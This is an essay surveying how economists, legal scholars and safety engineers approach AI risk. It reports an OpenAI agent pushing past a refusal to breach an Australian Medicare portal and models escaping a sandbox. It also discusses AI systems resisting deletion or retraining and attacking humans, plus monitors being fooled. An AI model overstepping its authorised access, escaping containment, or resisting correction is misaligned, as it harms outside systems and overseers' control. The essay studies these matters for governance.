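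### The case for slow adoption

Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, has also studied what to do if AI transforms the economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry chooses when to switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to be very harmful, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

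In one economic model of a risky new technology, waiting to adopt it is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will ever cause one. In the model's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. In this model, the industries that could do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous last. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

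Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a technology could do great damage, faster improvement justifies slower adoption. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so one that improves faster does more harm if it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their value. When the possible damage is small, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

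Jones's case for caution depended on risk aversion, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are not risk-averse. Their case depends on harm being irreversible. Their weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, they will learn less if they adopt it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that future work look at trials in a few industries.

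Economists who favour delay go against their field's habit. Joshua Gans (2024) points out that economists who study innovation usually worry about technology spreading too slowly, whereas people who call for a pause worry about it spreading too quickly.

### Taxes on harm that nobody can measure

Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax. If a factory's smoke does $20 of damage per tonne, a tax of $20 a tonne gives the owner a reason to prevent every tonne that costs less than $20 to prevent. To set the tax, the government needs to know how much damage a tonne of smoke does, but not how the factory could reduce its smoke.

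For a technology like AI, Acemoglu and Lensman derive a yearly tax on each industry that uses it. As a share of the industry's output, it is

tax = p × h / (r − g)

where p is the chance this year of a disaster that the industry cannot reverse, h is the yearly harm to others as a multiple of output, r is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate. In their example p starts at 0.5%, r is 4% and g is 2.6%. Suppose that h is 2. The tax is then 0.005 × 2 / 0.014, or 71% of output. A regulator who thought a disaster a tenth as likely would set it at 7%. With g at 3.8%, it would be 500%.

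Carbon taxes face a milder version of this problem. Experts disagreed widely about climate damage, but everyone could agree on what a tonne of carbon dioxide was, whereas AI has no such unit. Jones has asked whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI. This would be a crude deterrent, because a chip that forecasts the weather would be taxed the same as one that trains a dangerous model. The tax makes more sense as a way to fund safety research, which is how Jones presents it, because a government can raise money without knowing how much harm each chip does.

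A single tax rate for all industries also cannot change the order in which they adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so those companies might adopt AI early at almost any tax rate that other industries could bear. They therefore consider banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Regulators would still need to know roughly where the worst harm could occur, but they could start without putting an exact price on it. Like Guerreiro and colleagues, Acemoglu and Lensman began with their field's standard remedy and also saw a use for one from outside it. They think a tax and a ban would work better together than either alone.

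### Who decides, and who controls the AI

Jones's models have one planner who chooses for everybody, but under his own equations, people would choose differently depending on how much they consume. If γ is 2, a person who consumes half the average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, the average person up to 1.7%, and someone who consumes twice the average up to only 0.8%.

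Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to decide for everyone how much risk to accept, and these people's careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take such risks. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each thinks the others will race whatever it does, and that it might be safer than they are, so it races too. He suggested international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, as well as the tax on GPUs. Chevalier objects that Jones never says who would do the spending he recommends. A country that pays for AI safety also protects countries that pay nothing, and if rich countries slow down, poorer ones may have more reason to speed up.

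The models also need a probability of extinction, which nobody knows. Lashkari suggested a more cautious rule, under which society plans for the highest probability it considers plausible. Jones considers yearly risks of both 1% and 2% plausible, so under that rule society should not use the AI in his first model at all. Growiec and Prettner try to make the probability easier to discuss by splitting it into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that nobody can correct them if they go wrong later. If each is 50%, the chance of doom is 1/8 + 1/16, or about 19%. They found no surveys in which experts estimated the four separately.

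Gans doubts that a superintelligent AI would kill people. In *I think we will be ok*, he argues that it would do so only if people threatened it, and that they won't threaten something so valuable to them. He worries more about people misusing weaker AI before superintelligence arrives. But his argument covers only one motive. In Growiec and Prettner's simplest route to extinction, the AI doesn't feel threatened but uses the energy and materials that people need to live.

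Lashkari also asked about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or a few people gaining control of the economy and the government. These look the same as success in Jones's models, which assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. The field's framing does seem to matter here. Economists who add up consumption and lives will naturally ask how much risk to take, and can easily miss the question of who should hold power, although Lashkari, who raised it, is also an economist. In his 2026 talk, Jones said that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of wealth to redistribute. Whether anyone redistributed it would depend on who controlled the AI.

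## Legal scholars' proposals: liability, licensing and rights for AI systems

A government that taxes AI for the harm it might do has to estimate the cost of that harm in advance. Under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, courts set the amount after somebody is hurt. This works badly for a catastrophe, because the company responsible may be unable to pay, or no court may survive to make it pay. Legal scholars have suggested several ways to address this problem, three of which extend arrangements that lawyers know well: damages, professional licences, and the rights to own property and make contracts.

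### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema that an AI system might kill a million people. At the $10 million a life that American regulators use, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once the damages exceeded what the company and its insurer could pay, the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm got worse.

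Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to charge for such disasters early, through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. When an AI causes an accident that its maker can afford, the maker would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked. Suppose, to invent some figures, that releasing a model carries a 1-in-100 chance of an ordinary accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Then

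expected loss that nobody can collect = $10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million

extra damages for each ordinary accident = $100 million ÷ (1/100) = $10 billion

Before release, the company faces a 1% chance of paying the extra $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. That equals the expected cost of the catastrophe to everyone else, so the company has as much reason to prevent it as the public does.

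To set Weil's punitive damages, a court must estimate how likely the catastrophe was. A jury that put the chance at 1 in a million would add $1 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would add $100 billion. Robin Hanson's formula avoids this problem by counting warning signs. A post for the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because it responds to injuries that have already happened. That is an advantage of ordinary compensation, but I don't think it extends to Weil's punitive damages, which depend on the probability of something that did not happen.

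A company might also prevent ordinary accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. If it halves the chance of an ordinary accident and the extra damages stay at $10 billion, its expected cost falls to $50 million. A court that knew both probabilities would double the damages to $20 billion, and the company would gain nothing. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the ordinary accident also reduce the larger risk.

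Weil concedes that his plan, like Hanson's, does little about disasters for which there are no smaller, more likely accidents of the same kind. He is also not sure that any politically viable policy would help much with those.

### Solvency, insurance and proof

A large AI company might survive an award of $10 billion, but a start-up with $500 million could lose only what it had. Its expected cost would be $5 million instead of $100 million, so the plan would deter it far less. Weil therefore wants compulsory insurance. By February 2026, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him, he wanted the required cover to rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer with billions at stake would have good reason to inspect the model before covering it. But insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes. Some American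 states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages.

Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and the law greatly restricts punitive damages. The second gap may be harder to close, because in 2003 the US Supreme Court said the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the ordinary accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's extra $10 billion would be a thousand times the compensation.

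Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused their injury. For example, if a poisoner had consulted both a chatbot and a chemistry textbook, the victims' lawyers would probably have to show that the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

Weil (2024) puts his own field's remedy first in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Ramakrishnan is also a tort scholar, so expertise in tort law does not by itself lead people to rank it first.

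Weil favors liability mainly because it directly addresses what he sees as the central problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people. An economist would see the problem in much the same way, and Weil may have learned to see it that way from climate policy rather than tort law. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) introduces him as someone who mainly studies climate policy, where experts routinely describe pollution as a cost that polluters don't pay.

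### A licence to build AI

Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, thinks that lawsuits and government rules are not enough, because plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, and governments lack expertise and tend to favour the industry. She would start with the engineers who build AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Researchers who reviewed the tools found basic errors in training and testing, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though doctors were already using some.

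Under Sharma's plan, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would complete standard training, prove their competence, and follow technical and ethical rules written by their own profession. Colleagues or members of the public could accuse an engineer of malpractice before a professional tribunal, which could end the engineer's career. An engineer whose employer wanted to sell an untested hospital tool would have a strong reason to refuse. The employer could not easily find a replacement, because any other licensed engineer would face the same risk.

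Malpractice means falling below the standard of a competent colleague, so the profession first has to agree on a standard. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that AI engineers are ready for malpractice liability, because their field is young and has no agreed standard. Sharma replies that this is why they need a profession, which would force the field to mature.

Her reply is convincing for the Covid tools, because competent engineers already knew to avoid those mistakes. It is much weaker for the loss of control over advanced AI, because nobody yet has a reliable method for preventing it. If every competent engineer uses the same inadequate technique, none of them commits malpractice, however bad the outcome. The profession could forbid its members to build such systems, but that would be closer to a ban than to a standard of care.

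Sharma drew her proposal from medicine, accounting and engineering as well as law, and she thinks litigation and regulation, the tools lawyers use most, cannot solve the problem alone. Both points weigh against treating the proposal as a clear case of the law of the instrument, though it may look like one because lawyers themselves work under licences and discipline one another.

### Contracts with machines

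*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the strangest of the three proposals. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They expect that laws holding people responsible for AI will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. They would therefore give AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They aim to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious. In a commentary for LawAI, they point out that corporations already have these rights.

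Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AIs rights concerns AIs that have partly different goals from ours, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they could do enormous harm but would risk losing a war with humanity. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and overwhelmingly powerful ones would have no reason to keep a bargain. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about how suddenly AI could improve, it might pass through the moderately powerful stage before any legislature could act. Salib and Goldstein expect that stage to last much longer, partly because even a very capable AI might lose a lot in a war.

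Salib and Goldstein next assume that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma if AIs have no rights. A company will want to delete or retrain an AI that shares 40% of its goals if it can have one that shares 80%. The AI has reason to resist, and governments would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein assign a value to each outcome.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
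| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. But these values are assumptions. If a successful surprise attack were worth only 2,500, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. The topics listed for AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) include proxy wars between AIs and the difficulty of deciding what counts as one AI.

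Salib and Goldstein argue that simpler legal changes would not help. Punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might work if humans could exploit an AI for 5,000 and leave it 1,500. The AI would get more than the 1,000 it expects from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. If exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. An AI might also expect humans to abandon a promise that costs them money. A legislature could repeal property rights just as easily, but Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would want to keep these rights because both sides gain from trade.

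In their example, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Their calculation ignores discounting, including for the chance that trade will end. They say discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade would be 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking would yield more. With a 0.01% chance, the expected total would be 30,000, and trade would yield far more.

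Peace therefore depends on AIs wanting human work for a long time. As critics of economists' models point out, human work could become almost worthless if anyone can run another copy of an AI cheaply. Salib and Goldstein agree that AIs could copy themselves, but expect a shortage of chips or energy to limit how much the copies can do. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and never has enough chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, perhaps with a vaccine formula, so that it can use its computing power to find primes. This trade works because people can live without AI chips. If the scarce resource were energy, which people need to live, Salib and Goldstein say the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

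Even when trade is worth more than war, neither side wants to be the only one that doesn't attack. If trade is worth 5,001 and the other values stay the same, each side should attack unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the other won't. If trade is worth 10,000, each side needs to be only about 17% sure of this to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could build this trust by showing that humans intend to trade.

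Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence from human conflicts. About twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Yet Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking before its rival grew stronger, and humans would have the same motive to attack AIs that improved every year.

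The most serious worry about giving AIs property is that they would use their wealth to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but in their model an AI without rights attacks almost at once, so rights can only prevent or delay a war. Even so, a delay could mean that humans lose a war they might have won earlier. And if developers could learn to control such AIs without a war, giving them property would create an avoidable danger.

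The two scholars would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without oversight. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or reproduction. They argue that fines could deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose. I think enforcement is the weakest part of the plan, because regulators would have to detect secret self-improvement by systems that humans cannot reliably control.

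The proposal also depends on someone building AIs that keep their own earnings. AXRP's interview with Salib covers whether companies could do so profitably. A company that spent billions on training such an AI would need to recover the cost, perhaps by taking a share of its income. A larger share would leave the AI with less to gain from peace.

Contracts might be an obvious idea to a lawyer, but the case for them depends on game theory and on how long human work stays useful, which are subjects for economists as much as for lawyers.

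### Lawyers who distrust new law

Governments have mostly chosen risk regulation for AI, in which officials try to reduce a technology's dangers to an acceptable level without banning it or compensating each victim. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, explains that they borrowed this approach partly from environmental law. AI can resemble pollution, harming many people slightly in ways that are hard to trace to one cause. But Kaminski warns that governments also inherit the approach's known weaknesses, which she calls "policy baggage".

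One weakness of risk regulation is that it assumes people will use the technology and regulators need only improve it. Researchers found that facial recognition systems were notably bad at identifying Black women. A regulator who treats this as a technical fault will ask for better training data and approve the system once the error rates are equal, though nobody has asked whether the police should scan faces in the street at all. Risk regulation also handles hard-to-measure harms poorly, such as loss of dignity or autonomy.

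Kaminski criticized the draft EU AI Act and voluntary frameworks from Singapore and the US government for relying on fairly light rules, especially impact assessments, in which developers examine the likely effects of their own systems. She wanted regulators to use more of the available tools, including liability and stricter precautions. She thought they had relied on one familiar tool and neglected the others, much as Abraham Kaplan's small boy uses his hammer on everything.

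*Law Proofing the Future*, by Gregory Dickinson, published in a Harvard law journal in January 2026, criticizes lawmakers and scholars for responding to each new technology by calling for new law. Dickinson notes that members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills about AI in 2023 and 2024. In his account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that the rules go out of date and that large companies shape them to keep out competitors. After Mississippi required social media sites to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson would leave most problems to general rules against fraud, injury and breach of contract, which judges can adapt case by case.

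Dickinson's warning about hasty rules is reasonable, but his examples come mainly from printing, broadcasting, video games and the internet. Exaggerated fears about comic books are a poor guide to the risks of a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon. His alternative relies on courts learning from accidents, which is possible after a series of moderate ones but not after one that kills everybody. It is also a lawyer's tool, and older than the statutes he criticises.

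Weil would greatly expand tort law, while Dickinson would mostly leave it unchanged. Sharma thinks it is insufficient, and Salib and Goldstein would let AIs bring tort claims themselves. Scholars with legal training can clearly propose very different remedies.

### What legislatures had done by late 2026

No legislature appears to have adopted Weil's punitive damages, Sharma's licences for engineers, or property rights for AI systems.

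California's legislature passed a milder form of liability in SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later the state enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. This law is much closer to the risk regulation Kaminski describes than to Weil's plan.

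The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU passed a revised product liability directive in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence, and lets courts presume causation in some technically difficult cases. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It provides for compensation but not punitive damages, which are the part of Weil's plan meant for catastrophes.

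Some American states have moved against giving AI rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, and both would probably have to change those laws before an AI could own property or sue there.

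## Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers on preventing accidents

Two technical fields, both of which call their subject safety, work on preventing injuries rather than compensating people for them. Safety engineers have spent decades working on aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, and they look for weaknesses in the whole organisation that runs a machine. Machine-learning researchers train AI models on data, and when a model misbehaves they usually look for the fault in what it learned. The two fields can explain the same event very differently, as they can with a 2026 break-in at an Australian government website.

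### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) got into a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

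The government did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, and on 10 September emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, about three months after the breach. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

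### Looking for the fault in the model

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Machine-learning researchers have long described accidents in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined an accident as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had a different objective in mind. It sorted safety problems by where in the technical design things had gone wrong.

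On this view, the breach happened mainly because the agent kept going when it should have stopped. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal blocked it. Its training may have rewarded finishing a task more than stopping when blocked, although OpenAI has not published enough about this agent to confirm that. The remedy would be to change what training rewards, then test whether the new model stops.

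OpenAI used a test of this kind in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that keeps within its limits may give up too easily on difficult tasks.

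Rare failures are the hardest to remove by training and to detect by testing. When OpenAI looked back for misbehaviour, it reviewed billions of runs. Suppose an agent breaks into something once in a million runs, or about a thousand times in a billion. Training that makes the fault a hundred times rarer would still leave about ten break-ins. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million runs with no break-ins, on tasks that resemble the real ones.

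### Looking for missing constraints and feedback

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, argues that accidents involve the whole organisation around a machine and can happen even when every part works as designed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI. A safe organisation needs constraints, which keep the system out of dangerous states, and feedback, which warns people when a constraint is failing. The person or program controlling the system needs a goal, ways to act on the system and observe it, and an accurate picture of it. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because this picture is wrong.

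Leveson turned these ideas into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out its four steps. A rough version for the Medicare breach might look like this.

1. Decide which losses to prevent. One is unauthorised entry into other people's computer systems.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive. OpenAI's managers direct its researchers, the researchers direct the agent, and logs and monitors carry information back up.
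3. Find the unsafe control actions, including those that someone left out or took too late. OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to live websites, did not stop it when a website refused it, and told Australia 83 days afterwards.
4. Ask how each of these could have come about. Perhaps nobody was watching the run, or the company's rules were written with other models in mind.

The last suggestion has some support. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from late May 2026, applied its process for assessing severe risks to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. That doesn't prove the gap caused the breach, but a safety engineer would want to know whether it did.

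The same analysis finds causes within the Australian government. The portal was outdated, and staff checked the tip-off inbox once a day. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| | Machine-learning analysis | Safety-engineering analysis |
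|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The agent had not learned to stop when refused | OpenAI let it reach live websites without adequate limits or monitoring |
| Other causes | Tests did not reveal the fault beforehand | Slow reporting, an old portal, no detection by the government |
| Remedies | Retrain the model, test it again, withhold it if it fails | Restrict access, monitor runs as they happen, set up a direct line for reports, move the data |

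The two explanations are compatible. Better training would probably have led the agent to stop, and blocking its access to the portal would have kept it from starting. Faster reporting might have prevented later breaches, though not this one. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach in June, it would have had a few weeks to tighten its controls before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

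OpenAI has since adopted remedies from both groups. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (how well its goals match what people want) during research, and should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Once customers use a model, they often want it to go online, so its training matters more. This reason for using a different mix of remedies at each stage does not depend on anyone's profession.

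The Hugging Face breach also exposed a weakness in the engineers' approach. OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Unlike steam behind a pressure valve, an AI agent may do something like study the barriers around it to find a way past them.

Leveson also teaches that "blame is the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment tend not to report problems. Australia's taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. Since OpenAI found and reported the breach itself, prosecuting it could make other companies less willing to look for such incidents. Ketan Ramakrishnan gave a similar warning about lawsuits. But OpenAI waited a month to tell the victim, which weakens the case for relying on its goodwill.

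### What engineers said about AI safety research

Safety engineers and their allies had criticised AI safety research for years before the breach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, compared three problems from the 2016 list with real failures. In one of these failures, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after failing to identify her as she crossed the road. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. The paper says that US accident investigators gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

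That overstates the finding. According to a later chapter by Dobbe, the investigators named the operator's role as the probable cause and Uber's safety culture as the reason for several contributing factors. The safety culture still mattered a great deal, and better image recognition alone would not have fixed it. But Raji and Dobbe picked cases to match the problems on the list, so we can't use their paper to estimate how often accidents have organisational causes.

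Another complaint, made by Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, was that AI developers confused safety with a system doing what its makers intend. Engineers distinguish the two. For example, a self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn, which is an ordinary requirement. A safety requirement would forbid it to cross the line if that forced another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Khlaaf classed alignment as an ordinary requirement because a system can do exactly what its makers want and still hurt somebody else. This criticism is somewhat weaker now, since testing whether a model stays within its authorisation also protects outsiders.

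Dobbe (2025) argued most directly that experts' disciplines shape how they frame AI safety, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote. He found it understandable that a field full of computer scientists and software engineers would use the concepts of those disciplines. He thought this had led them to treat safety as the reliability of a model. But a government can use a perfectly reliable face-recognition system to persecute people, and a weather model that is often wrong may cause no accidents because pilots know how to respond to sudden changes.

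Dobbe called safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. For many dangerous settings he recommended simpler systems that are "more amenable to systems engineering". This looks rather like the law of the instrument, since it asks people to choose technology that suits his field's methods. He does argue, though, that nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from a model nobody understands. His advice is for organisations deciding whether to use AI, but Services Australia had not chosen to use OpenAI's agent. Banning general-purpose AI from its own offices would not have prevented the breach.

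In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies about two of the engineers' methods, STPA and an older one. Most welcomed the structure the methods would give their work, but a product manager said they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people who had not tried the methods on a real project, and only two of the 30 were engineers. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society, a question that social scientists often accuse engineers of neglecting.

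### Models that nobody fully specified

The best reply to the engineers is that their methods depend on knowing what each part is supposed to do. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, the older method in the interviews, analysts list a part's functions and the ways each can fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. This works for a brake, but a large language model has no such list of functions. One researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that the boundaries between functions disappear inside large models.

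Khlaaf concedes much of this. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so inspecting the design can't establish how the model will behave. She proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car might be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. Developers would assess a general model separately for each use, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. But the Medicare agent went outside its task even though that task was already narrow, so defining a domain helps only if something enforces it.

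The safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed a way to enforce limits on an AI system without understanding its model. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) summarises their proposal as putting less trust in the opaque AI component and more in monitors, guards and simpler parts around it. A guard that lets an agent reach only an approved list of websites is fairly easy to check, even if no one understands the agent. It is much harder to build a simple guard that can tell whether a chemistry answer will help a student or a poisoner. Their approach is therefore better suited to limiting what AI systems can reach than to judging the advice they give.

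### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It later spread to aircraft, cars and offshore oil and gas.

A safety case for testing an AI agent might claim that the agent will not break into outsiders' computers. Three smaller claims could support this: the agent can't reach those computers, it wouldn't try to enter them if it could, and a monitor would stop it if it tried. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail once in a million times. But a model clever enough to escape its sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. If the three always failed together, the chance would be 1 in 100, so a good safety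 case has to list the safeguards and argue that they are independent.

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, complain that most safety cases for AI argue only that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they base their argument for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its development, rather than on the fact that it didn't crash in tests. A safety case limited to release would also not have covered the Medicare breach, because the company had not yet released the agent.

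OpenAI's version partly answers this objection. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

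The September guidelines combine practices from both fields. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that they cover training data, the programs that grade a model's work, and tests of its alignment. They also call for staff to record dissent in advance, senior leaders to approve runs, and the company to investigate incidents and publish its findings. Engineers would recognise these procedures from other dangerous industries.

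OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but still not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, which may leave out the one that matters. Engineers call a related problem "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality for approving whatever the company already planned to do.

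Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's numerical methods to work poorly for AI, but they defend a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. No cost is out of proportion to even a tiny reduction in an infinite harm, so the principle doesn't help with human extinction, whose severity seems infinite, although Feakins and colleagues suggest it does. Charles Jones avoided the problem by putting a finite value on each life. A safety case for extinction risk would need a similar figure, which engineering can't supply.

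### Who checks the safety case

A company that writes and approves its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, is meant to bring in outside scrutiny. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

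OpenAI had already signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, which it says fulfils its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of organisations but says they will get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test claims such as that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

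All four organisations specialise in testing AI models or studying how they work, so the people checking OpenAI's safety cases come largely from the field that built the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "abstraction error", which means judging a whole organisation's risk from one part of it. Apollo's claims cover how models behave and whether anyone would detect that behaviour, but not how soon OpenAI would warn the owner of a system that its agent had entered, which was Albanese's main complaint.

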